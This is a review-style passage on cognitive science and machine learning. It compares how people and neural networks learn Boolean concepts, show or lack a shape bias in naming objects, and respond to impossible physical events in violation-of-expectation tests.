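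Kruschke (1992) addressed this problem with ALCOVE, a network that has one hidden unit for each training object and one attention strength for each feature, shared by all the hidden units. When the network sees object x, the activation of the hidden unit for stored object j is

exp(−c Σ α_i |h_ji − x_i|)

where h_ji is the stored object's value on feature i, α_i is the attention to that feature and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Training adjusts both the attention strengths and the weights from the hidden units to the categories.

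For example, when c and all three attention strengths are 1, 61% of a Type II object's total similarity to the eight stored objects comes from its own category. The average for Type IV is 69%, so Type IV should be easier. If attention shifts entirely to the first two features, with strengths of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the Type II figure rises to 70%. The Type IV average falls to 66%, because all three features matter there.

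ALCOVE can reproduce both human orders of difficulty, because it loses its advantage on Type II if its attention strengths are fixed. But Kruschke gave it a separate attention strength for each feature, so ALCOVE's success does not show that a general-purpose network would learn to select features.

### Networks trained from scratch or given a prior

Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) trained networks from scratch on Boolean concepts and found that the networks learned logically simpler concepts more easily, as people do, without being specially designed to. This general trend does not settle the question about Type II, because a network could follow it across many concepts and still have unusual difficulty learning exclusive-or.

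Marinescu and colleagues tried to give a small neural network the prior of the Rational Rules model. They sampled 10,000 concepts from the model's grammar and used them to meta-learn the network's starting weights. In one test, the network learned from nine labelled objects with four features each and then classified all 16 possible objects. Its answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 98% for Rational Rules.

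The same network with random starting weights gave every object a 52% chance of belonging to category A and accounted for none of the variation. It had learned almost nothing from the brief training, so this result provides little evidence about which concepts would be hard for such a network to learn with more training.

The meta-trained network generally followed the classic order of difficulty on the six types. But Type II was harder than Type III for the network when b was 1 or 2, and for Rational Rules only when b was 1. The network failed more seriously in a test whose rule was also an exclusive-or, with objects belonging to category A if their third and fourth features matched. It learned the eight training objects almost perfectly, but on all eight new objects it favoured the opposite category from people. By the end of training, people put an object with all four features at 0 in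 category A 66% of the time, and the network did so 14% of the time. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the network had trained on few similar concepts because the rule had a low prior probability.

Jagadish and colleagues took the prior from descriptions of everyday problems instead of a grammar. They used Claude 2, a language model from 2023, to generate about 10,000 classification problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. They then trained a small transformer to predict each item's category from the earlier items in the same problem. The trained transformer then learned the six types in context. They called this model ERMI, for ecologically rational meta-learned inference, and compared it with two networks trained on artificial problems.

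| Mean error over 15 blocks | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| ERMI | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Network trained on linear problems | 6.9% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 42.0% |
| Network trained on problems from random networks | 1.7% | 34.1% | 15.3% | 2.3% | 23.7% | 39.8% |

ERMI's error rates are the closest to people's, but the unrounded error rates of all three networks follow the general order I, IV, III, V, II, VI. ERMI's errors on Types II to V differ by less than one percentage point, so their exact order is uncertain, but they show no sign of an advantage on Type II. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) nevertheless state in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* that ERMI's learning curves follow the same order as people's.

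Claude 2 also followed the general order when Jagadish and colleagues tested it directly on descriptions such as "Small Black Triangle". Its mean error was 5.2% on Type II and between 3.7% and 4.8% on Types III to V. They had prompted it to learn a rule based on the features, the kind of instruction that tends to give people an advantage on Type II. Difficulty separating the features cannot easily explain these results, because all the networks received each feature as a separate number or word.

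ERMI did somewhat better at predicting individual choices. In a replication with 96 adults, it was the best of eight models for an estimated 43% of participants. The rational model of categorization was best for 41%, so the data hardly distinguish between the two. This older Bayesian model groups similar objects into clusters, and it also lacks the Type II advantage.

### Language models learning rules from examples

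*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether language models find longer rules harder. Each prompt contained 20 labelled examples of an invented word, "bnik". For instance, Alice might have "bnik of the apples" when she has 10 out of 15 but not when she has 3 out of 10. The paper measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators, such as "greater than" and "and", in its shortest description. "Between five and ten", for example, has a complexity of three.

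As complexity rose from one to five, accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B, the largest of the four models, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B. Across the models, the correlation between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. Each correlation used only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B was not statistically significant. The study had no human participants, so it shows a similar general trend but not whether people and models find the same concepts hard.

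*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares language models with people on 112 rules from an earlier experiment. Participants saw sets of one to five shapes that varied in size, colour and form, and had to work out what made an object "wudsy". Thirty-four rules combined features with operators such as "and", "or" and exclusive-or. The other 78 also involved relations within a set, such as being the only blue object. About 22 people learned each rule. The models received the same sets as text, with the correct labels for earlier sets.

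For rules about features, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of the objects correctly, and people labelled 93.2% correctly. For rules about relations within a set, GPT-4 scored 73.7%, Gemma 7B 78.4% and people 79.2%. Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as Bayesian models with built-in logical operators, which had previously given the best fit. They argue that language models may therefore offer a different theory of how people represent logical concepts.

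When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using, its final answer was equivalent to the correct rule for 44% of the rules about features. The Bayesian model's most probable rule was equivalent for 82%. GPT-4 did especially badly on three exclusive-or rules. For "circle or blue, but not both", its final answer was a list of particular coloured circles, which accounted for only 71% of the labels. The Bayesian model found such rules easily because it had a built-in operator for "if and only if". When it was not asked to state a rule, GPT-4 was more accurate than the bottom quarter of people on all 34 rules about features, so it could label objects well under rules that it could not describe.

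That result fits the emergentist account fairly well, since the models had no built-in logical operators. But the models were pretrained on human text, so the result is weak evidence about how children learn. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle exclusive-or differently.

### Learning curves and early guesses

People and networks can also reach the same accuracy at different speeds. People kept improving on most of the six types until the end of the 15 blocks, while ERMI's errors levelled off after four blocks. Exponential curves fitted to the errors gave a learning rate of 0.44 for people and 1.24 for ERMI.

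Another experiment found that people changed strategy later than ERMI. People sorted 14 nonsense words, made from six variable parts, into two groups. For the first five blocks, a prototype model, which compares each item with a typical member of each group, described their choices best. After that, an exemplar model, which compares each item with all the remembered members, did better. ERMI shifted in the same direction, but its choices were closer to the exemplar model's from the second block onwards. Jagadish and colleagues suggest that limiting the network's computational resources might make it shift at a speed closer to people's.

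At the very start of learning, people and networks can make similar mistakes. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) taught people over three days which plants went with which planets. Some plants went with many planets and others with only a few. A learner who ignores the planets and minimizes squared error should always give the average of the correct answers:

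ŷ = (1/N) Σ y_i

where y_i is the correct answer for example i and N is the number of examples. A plant that goes with half the planets would get a response of 0.5 every time.

Both people and networks went through an early phase like this, in which they chose the most widely shared plants too often, including for planets where those plants did not belong. A second group of people did the same. The six types of Shepard and colleagues cannot reveal this phase because their base rate is always one half.

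In networks, one cause of the early phase is the bias term, also called a unit's threshold term. Every example helps adjust it, so the network can learn the average answer before it learns to tell the inputs apart. Another cause is features that the inputs share. Linear networks without bias terms skipped the early phase when their inputs had nothing in common. Convolutional networks without bias terms still went through it when they learned from handwritten digits, because images of different digits share many pixels. The phase disappeared when the researchers moved each kind of digit to a separate part of a larger image. The experiment cannot show which of the two causes could explain the human results.

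### Finding the odd quadrilateral

Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, looked for a preference for simple descriptions in vision. Each display contained six quadrilaterals. Five were the same shape at different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner moved. The basic shape ranged from a square to a quadrilateral with no right angles, parallel sides or equal sides.

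People found the odd shape more easily when the other five were regular. This held for French adults and kindergarten children, and for Himba adults in Namibia with little or no formal schooling. Baboons learned to pick the odd one out and did better than chance with quadrilaterals, but regularity did not help them as it helped people. Convolutional networks trained to name photographs predicted the baboons' errors well. To predict people's errors, the researchers needed a model that described each shape by exact properties such as right angles and parallel sides. They took this as evidence that people represent shapes symbolically.

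Results from larger pretrained networks have since weakened that conclusion. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that such networks were more sensitive to regularity, and so closer to people, despite having no built-in symbols for geometric properties. Sensitivity to regularity therefore does not prove that a learner uses explicit symbols. However, these networks had trained on enormous collections of images, in which buildings, screens and other rectangular objects are common, so they may have needed far more experience of regular shapes than a kindergarten child has had.

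## Testing whether shape or texture decides what an object is called

Shape also guides how children learn the names of things. In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar wooden toy and called it a "dax". According to Scientific American, a researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the dax's shape but were larger or smaller, some had its size but were made of cloth or sponge, and others had its size and texture but a different shape. The researcher either pointed to each toy and asked "is this a dax?" or held up two and asked which one was the dax. Two- and three-year-olds used the name for toys of the same shape rather than the same size or texture. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias.

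Children acquire at least part of the shape bias by learning words. Smith and colleagues (2002) spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for categories whose members shared a shape, and the infants began to extend other new names by shape. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes two explanations, which follow the structured and emergentist accounts. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the child infers an overhypothesis, a general belief about categories, such as that things with the same name have the same shape. Suppose a child starts by treating every possible share of categories organized by shape as equally likely. After n categories that all turn out to be organized by shape, the probability that the next one will be is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 5/6 after four categories. The child can then see a single dax and infer which other toys are probably daxes. In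 an associative model, the learner gradually links names with shapes and needs no explicit belief about categories.

The training study fits both explanations. Qiu and Leong cite work by Feinman and Lake in which simple networks learned a shape bias from three or four examples, so a learner doesn't need built-in rules about categories to pick up the bias quickly.

### Shape against colour

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave a version of the children's test to Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three photographs: a probe object, an object with the same shape but a different colour, and an object with the same colour but a different shape. The network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the probe was given the name of the object whose embedding was closer to its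 own. Inception matched the probe by shape on 68% of trials with photographs of toys from Smith's laboratory and on 97% with photographs from the web.

Ritter and colleagues also found that networks with the same architecture but different random seeds varied greatly in shape bias, although they classified images about equally well. The bias fluctuated within a single network during training too, so one trained network is weak evidence about the shape bias of its architecture. The test left out texture, which can be a much better guide than colour to what an object is.

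### How cue-conflict images work

Networks can often recognize an object without seeing its overall shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) report in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70% of the time. They first tested whether ordinary networks relied on texture by removing it, leaving silhouettes or outlines. The networks did much worse than people, but this could have been because they had never seen such pictures in training.

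They therefore made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture suggest different answers but the surface still looks fairly natural. They used style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image to meet two targets inside a trained network. The features at each place should match those of a photograph of an object, and the correlations between features, averaged over the whole image, should match those of a photograph of a texture. One image showed a cat with an elephant's skin.

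The objects came from 160 photographs in 16 categories, and the textures from 48 photographs in the same categories. Some textures were fur or skin, while others showed many copies of an object, such as a crowd of bottles. All four networks classified every source photograph correctly. Geirhos and colleagues combined these objects and textures into 1,280 images, which later researchers also used to measure error consistency. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a patterned mask, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

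Of the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For networks, this percentage has become the usual definition of shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 500 others. Its shape bias is 300/(300 + 200), or 60%. A network with 600 shape answers, 400 texture answers and no others also scores 60%, although it recognizes twice as many shapes and textures. If 100 of the first network's texture answers had matched neither cue instead, its score would rise to 75% without any improvement in recognizing shapes.

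Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for instance, calculates a score for each category and reports the median.

### Training data, scale and language

To test whether the training images caused the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved an object's outline, but its texture no longer indicated its category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. The network limited to 9 × 9 patches reached only 10% top-five accuracy on the stylized images, which confirms that local texture was no longer enough to classify them.

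The same architecture could therefore score above or below 50%, depending on its training data. But the higher score may not mean the network had learned shapes better. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that hiding the texture in the background of the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training did, so stylized training may partly teach a network to ignore texture outside the object.

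Milder changes to the training images also increase shape bias. Hermann and colleagues (2020) showed this in convolutional networks using data augmentation, which randomly alters the images, for example by blurring them or changing their colours.

The effects of model size and language training are less clear. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks shifted markedly towards shape when trained with guidance from language. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested several large pretrained models on the original cue-conflict images. Three were OpenCLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, and three were DINOv2 models, which learn from images alone. Only one OpenCLIP model showed a statistically significant preference for shape, and it was not the largest. All three DINOv2 models showed this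 preference, so a network can come to prefer shape without language training.

Kim and colleagues report significance levels for these models but not percentages, so the size of their preferences is unclear. The original scores of 17% to 43% came from networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so they are weak evidence about the large models that researchers use now.

### Unequal signal strength

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance explained much of the networks' preference for texture. They first trained small networks on artificial images with ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each category combined two features, and test images mixed features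 from different categories. The networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed.

They then altered the original cue-conflict images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. One change replaced the background with white, and another also shrank the object. Halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but cuts the area of its texture to a quarter. The last three columns of the table combine each score with the share of images on which the network chose either cue.

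| Change to the images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

With a white background, the network gave about three times as many shape answers, so the effect was not just a loss of texture recognition. The last row shows that the formula can give a higher shape bias even when the network gives fewer shape answers. This happened when the objects were reduced from half size to quarter size, because texture answers fell by a larger proportion than shape answers.

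In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background to white and used a test closer to the one given to children. The network's embedding of one image was compared with its embeddings of a shape match and a texture match, so every trial counted as a choice of one or the other. ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white one. Vision transformers, including CLIP, reached 70% to 80%. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses blurring and colour changes but no labels, reached nearly 100%.

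However, a white background does not always produce a preference for shape. In earlier experiments, researchers filled silhouettes with textures, and networks still favoured texture. Wolff and Wolff point out that a silhouette loses the contours inside an object, which style transfer keeps.

Unequal signal strength also cannot explain why people and networks differed, because people saw the same textured backgrounds and nearly always chose the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background. That would still be a difference from human vision, but not a preference for the texture of the object itself.

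### Textures that contain shapes, and icons that show them

A crowd of bottles contains many bottle outlines, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognizing small shapes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture cues in the original images also contained colour and parts of outlines. Kim and colleagues found statistical evidence that texture cues contain shape. For each category, they compared networks' accuracy on the texture cue in cue-conflict images with their accuracy on pictures that contained only shape. The two were correlated, which should not happen if the texture cue contains no shape.

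The textures were also hard for people to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two observers. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Some people in the original experiment may have chosen the shape because they could not identify the texture.

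The response screen could also have pushed people toward choosing by shape. Burgert and colleagues and Tartaglini and colleagues note that its icons showed the outlines of objects. Someone who noticed both a cat's shape and an elephant's skin might have clicked on the cat because its icon resembled what they had just seen. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words in their experiment, but they also used different images, so the size of the icons' effect remains unknown.

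Limiting the answers to 16 categories causes a different problem for networks. If a network's first guess for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list changes its answer to "cat", which counts as a correct shape answer. Kim and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 20% accuracy on shape and 30% on texture with the restricted list, compared with 4% and 21% when they could give any label. Using the formula, these averages give a shape bias of 40% with the restricted list and 16% with the full one. The restricted list therefore made networks look more like people, which is the opposite of the textured backgrounds' effect.

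### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict. They then measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A filter smoothed the texture but kept most edges, and converting to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any given photograph. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same learner's accuracy on the original photographs.

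| Learner | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

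Shuffled pieces keep their texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have stayed accurate on the 6 × 6 grid. The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on local shape, which may have looked like texture bias in the original experiment. With better training, the same architecture kept 62%, and CLIP came very close to people. EfficientNet kept just 24% despite modern training.

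The results do not rule out that the standard network relies on texture. By the researchers' own measurements, the filter removed only about half of the texture, so the rest may have been enough for the network to use. Even this partial smoothing reduced the network's accuracy by about a fifth, and people's by about a fiftieth. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some networks had trained on images with missing patches, which could have prepared them for the shuffled ones.

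The two studies also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues treated a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues counted the contours of an object's parts as shape. Under either definition, the standard network relied on small details more than people did.

The training images also affect which cues a network uses. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied heavily on texture and colour when trained on aerial and satellite photographs, but tended to depend on colour when trained on medical images. Fields and housing estates have characteristic textures, so texture helps a network recognize them.

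### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict test, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, including clocks and hourglasses, are easy to recognize by shape, and ten, including strawberries and brain coral, by texture. Each image presents one cue as cleanly as possible. People agreed much more about these images than about the cue-conflict images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

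The researchers also replaced the ratio with a separate score for each cue. A network ranks all the labels it knows, and its sensitivity to shape is

(1/N) Σ 1/r_i

where N is the number of shape images and r_i is the position of the correct label for image i. A network that ranks the correct label first, second and fourth on three images has a sensitivity of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. The sensitivity to texture uses the same formula on the texture images. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a preference, but a reader can also see whether a network uses both cues well or neither.

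ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the original ones. Kim and colleagues then tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different kinds of training. They expected four kinds to increase the preference for shape. All four showed significant increases on the new images, but only two showed increases on the original images. Adversarial training, which makes networks resist tiny pixel changes, also showed an increase on the original images, although the researchers had not expected it to affect the preference. It showed no effect on the new images.

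This is moderate evidence that the new test is better. Its results matched the researchers' expectations, but those expectations could be wrong, and two of the groups contained only three networks each. The new test also measures something different. It measures how well a network recognizes clocks by shape and coral by texture, but not which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted in one image. A network could be equally sensitive to both and still follow texture whenever they conflicted.

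The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim. ResNet-50 and similar networks with ordinary ImageNet training usually classify an image by texture when the texture covers both the object and its background, whereas people usually classify it by shape. The icons and unclear textures may have inflated the human figure of 95.9%, but the inflation would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between people and networks. The evidence does not support the broader claim that convolutional networks inherently prefer texture, because different training or a plain background can reverse the result for the same architecture.

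### New objects and few labels

Cue-conflict images show familiar categories, whereas the children in the 1988 study had never seen a dax. To test networks on unfamiliar objects, Tartaglini and colleagues combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures to make 256 new objects on white backgrounds. Networks chose the shape match less often than with familiar objects, and some mostly chose the texture match when the objects were large. When the objects appeared in different places, an untrained ResNet-50 chose shape at about the chance rate. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, chose shape more often than their untrained versions. The trained networks had therefore learned a shape bias that extended to new objects, although it was weaker and less stable than people's.

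A trained network given this test has already learned from a million or more photographs. Qiu and Leong instead trained their network only on the few pairs of pictures that they also showed to children. When one of the six pairs was labelled and the pairs made the relevant feature easy to spot, children identified 100% of the members of categories defined by shape. The network classified 53% of the pictures correctly, barely above chance. With all six pairs labelled, it reached 80%, below the 90% it reached for categories defined by size or by pattern.

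Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points overall when irrelevant features also varied within the pairs, but their accuracy on shape did not change significantly. For the network, such variation removed most of the benefit of extra labels on shape. The children thus expected shape to matter from the start, while the network had to learn this. The network's ease with size and pattern fits Wolff and Wolff's finding about signal strength, because both features can change many pixels.

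### Vision-language models and invented names

Vision-language models can take the children's test almost directly, because they accept both pictures and questions. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini on new photographs of toy blocks. In one task, a model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. In another, it saw several blocks with the same invented name and judged whether the name also applied to blocks that matched only in shape or only in colour. In a third, it had to pick the odd one out.

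The models generally favoured shape over colour. In both naming tasks, this preference was stronger with photographs than with descriptions such as "a red cube". On the odd-one-out task, Claude's shape preference was stronger with text, and GPT-4o mini's difference was in the same direction but not significant. All three models relied more on shape when the description mentioned shape before colour. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first feature as more important, since people tend to mention what is relevant. A single score therefore cannot describe these models' shape bias, because it depends on how the examples are presented.

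*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. The researchers generated images of 90 objects, some familiar and some invented, and altered them in up to 20 steps by deforming the shape, changing the texture, or adding or removing parts. Thirty people saw pairs of original and altered images and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same invented name. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, answered the same question.

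For both people and models, changing an object's shape made its name less acceptable than changing its texture did. But the models applied the names too broadly, to altered objects that people rejected. The comparison between shape and texture is inexact, because twenty steps of deformation may change an object more than twenty steps towards a new texture.

In a separate test where the models had to supply the name themselves, they used the invented name least often for familiar objects. GPT-4o mini in particular tended to use the ordinary word instead. Children show a similar tendency, called mutual exclusivity, when they assume that an object has only one name and apply a new word to something they cannot yet name. The models may do this simply because the ordinary word often accompanied such objects in their training data.

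## Testing networks with infant experiments on physical events

Young infants cannot say what they expect an object to do, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants see a possible event and a matched impossible one. If they look longer at the impossible event, it may have conflicted with something they expected. Computer scientists now give networks the same kind of test, using prediction error in place of looking time.

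### The drawbridge experiment

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't yet understand that hidden objects still exist. But searching requires lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy, and young infants may be unable to combine the two actions. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) therefore introduced a test that required only looking.

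The researchers tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days. Each infant first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infant lost interest, a process called habituation. The researchers then placed a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, then returned to reveal the box still in place. A one-way mirror and a second, identical screen produced the illusion. The box was out of sight for about ten seconds of each 12-second cycle.

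The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already seen its 180-degree swing many times. If they had forgotten the hidden box, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new. A control experiment, with the box beside the screen and out of its path, suggested that they were not simply drawn to the longer swing. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that hidden objects continue to exist and that solid objects cannot pass through each other. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) extended the method to younger infants.

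Many psychologists see such results as evidence for core knowledge, the hypothesis that infants are born with systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. The proposed object system consists of a few general principles and leaves out some of what adults expect of objects. For example, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) found that four-month-olds' looking times were consistent with the principle that objects move on continuous paths, but the infants showed no sign of relating an object's speed to the time it spent behind a screen.

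### Novelty and familiarity

Infants sometimes prefer new events and sometimes prefer familiar ones, especially when they are still learning what they are seeing. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, pointed out that the impossible event contained the familiar swing, so a preference for that swing would produce the same result as surprise.

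Their model starts from a general level of looking, L. It adds S if the swing differs from the one in habituation and subtracts S if it is the same. It does the same with B for the presence of the block. Finally, it adds P for an impossible event and subtracts P for a possible one. After habituation to the 180-degree swing with no block, the extra time that infants spend on the impossible event is

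(L − S + B + P) − (L + S + B − P) = 2P − 2S

Suppose the difference is six seconds. Either surprise (P = 3, S = 0) or a preference for the familiar swing (P = 0, S = −3) could explain it. Habituating infants to the 120-degree swing with the block would distinguish the two explanations. The difference would then be 2P + 2S, which is six seconds if infants are surprised and minus six if they prefer what is familiar.

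Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events and tested them all on the same four. How long the infants looked depended on whether an event was new or familiar, not on whether it was impossible. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarization trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as this explanation predicts.

These results considerably weaken the drawbridge evidence. However, the first experiment had only 12 infants in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect of impossibility, and a preference for the familiar swing should also have appeared in the 1985 control experiment. Evidence for early object knowledge also comes from other events. *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments on containment,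 collision and support, and cites evidence of object permanence at two and a half months.

### From looking time to prediction error

To test a network, researchers prepare two videos that match except for a physical violation. In IntPhys, a widely used set of simulated videos, an object might disappear behind a screen or change shape there. The network, whose weights stay fixed during the test, receives some frames as context and predicts what comes next. The researchers measure how far the prediction is from the actual frames and calculate

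surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gives 50%. Networks need no habituation, but they can still respond to irrelevant differences, such as more movement in one of the videos. Testing untrained networks helps detect this problem, because their accuracy should be close to 50% if the videos are well matched.

The researchers must also decide what the network should predict. Predicting pixels means predicting every shadow and surface detail, most of which has nothing to do with the violation. A network that predicts learned features can leave out unpredictable detail, but it may also leave out a property that the test depends on. During training, it can also make prediction trivially easy by giving every frame nearly the same features, which *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) calls collapse.

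The number of context frames matters because a network that sees too few may miss the hidden object, while one that predicts only a short way ahead may never reach the violation. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, chose the context length that gave the best accuracy for each physical principle. This can inflate scores, since guessing on 60 pairs and reporting the best of five independent attempts would give an average of about 57.5% rather than 50%. Garrido and colleagues applied the same selection to every method, and found that a fixed context of two frames reduced their network's accuracy only slightly.

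Finally, a network produces an error at each moment of a video, and researchers can score the video by the mean or the maximum of these errors. Suppose an impossible video has an error of 0.5 at 19 moments and 0.9 at the violation, while an unrelated, visually busier possible video has an error of 0.55 throughout. The means are 0.52 and 0.55, so the possible video looks more surprising, but the maximum correctly ranks the impossible video higher. In matched pairs, the mean is usually better because the rest of the scene contributes about equally to both videos, whereas the maximum may come from an ordinary event, such as a new object entering the scene. Garrido and colleagues found this pattern on IntPhys. When they judged videos singly for object permanence, impossible and possible videos differed by about 0.6 standard deviations using the mean and 1.5 using the maximum.

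### ADEPT and PLATO

Networks differ in how much knowledge of objects their designers build in. ADEPT, which Smith and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the most built-in knowledge. It converts each frame into a rough description of the objects in it, and a physics simulator moves those objects forward many times with small random variations. This predicts a range of possible positions, even for objects out of sight. Particle filtering then keeps the predictions that fit the next frame and discards the others. Surprise is high when none of the predictions fits well.

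Dasgupta and colleagues report that, after training on 1,000 videos of colliding objects, ADEPT correctly predicted where hidden objects should be and reproduced adults' judgments about surprising scenes. This shows that explicit object representations and a physics simulator are enough to reproduce those judgments. It provides little evidence about where such knowledge comes from, because ADEPT's designers supplied the physics.

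Piloto and colleagues introduced PLATO in 2022. It learns physics but still gets help finding objects. *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that PLATO's perception module uses an outline of each object in the image and turns each object into a list of numbers. A second module learns to predict those numbers in the next frame. Piloto and colleagues found that PLATO could learn several physical principles from video and that its success depended critically on representing separate objects.

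Dai and colleagues also showed why prediction alone is not enough. In one of their scenes, two cubes fall behind a wall, which then lifts to reveal three. The scene is possible because one cube could have been there from the start, but a model that only predicts forward would make a large error. They extended PLATO's design with a module that infers hidden objects from the rest of the video, and the new model matched human judgments better than PLATO did.

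### V-JEPA's results by physical principle

V-JEPA is trained to predict the features of large hidden blocks of a video, without being given object outlines or a simulator. Garrido and colleagues tested its largest version, trained on about two million videos, without any further training. It identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP (also simulated) and 62% in InfLevel-lab (filmed). On a separate set of IntPhys videos, it did at least as well as adults on every physical principle tested.

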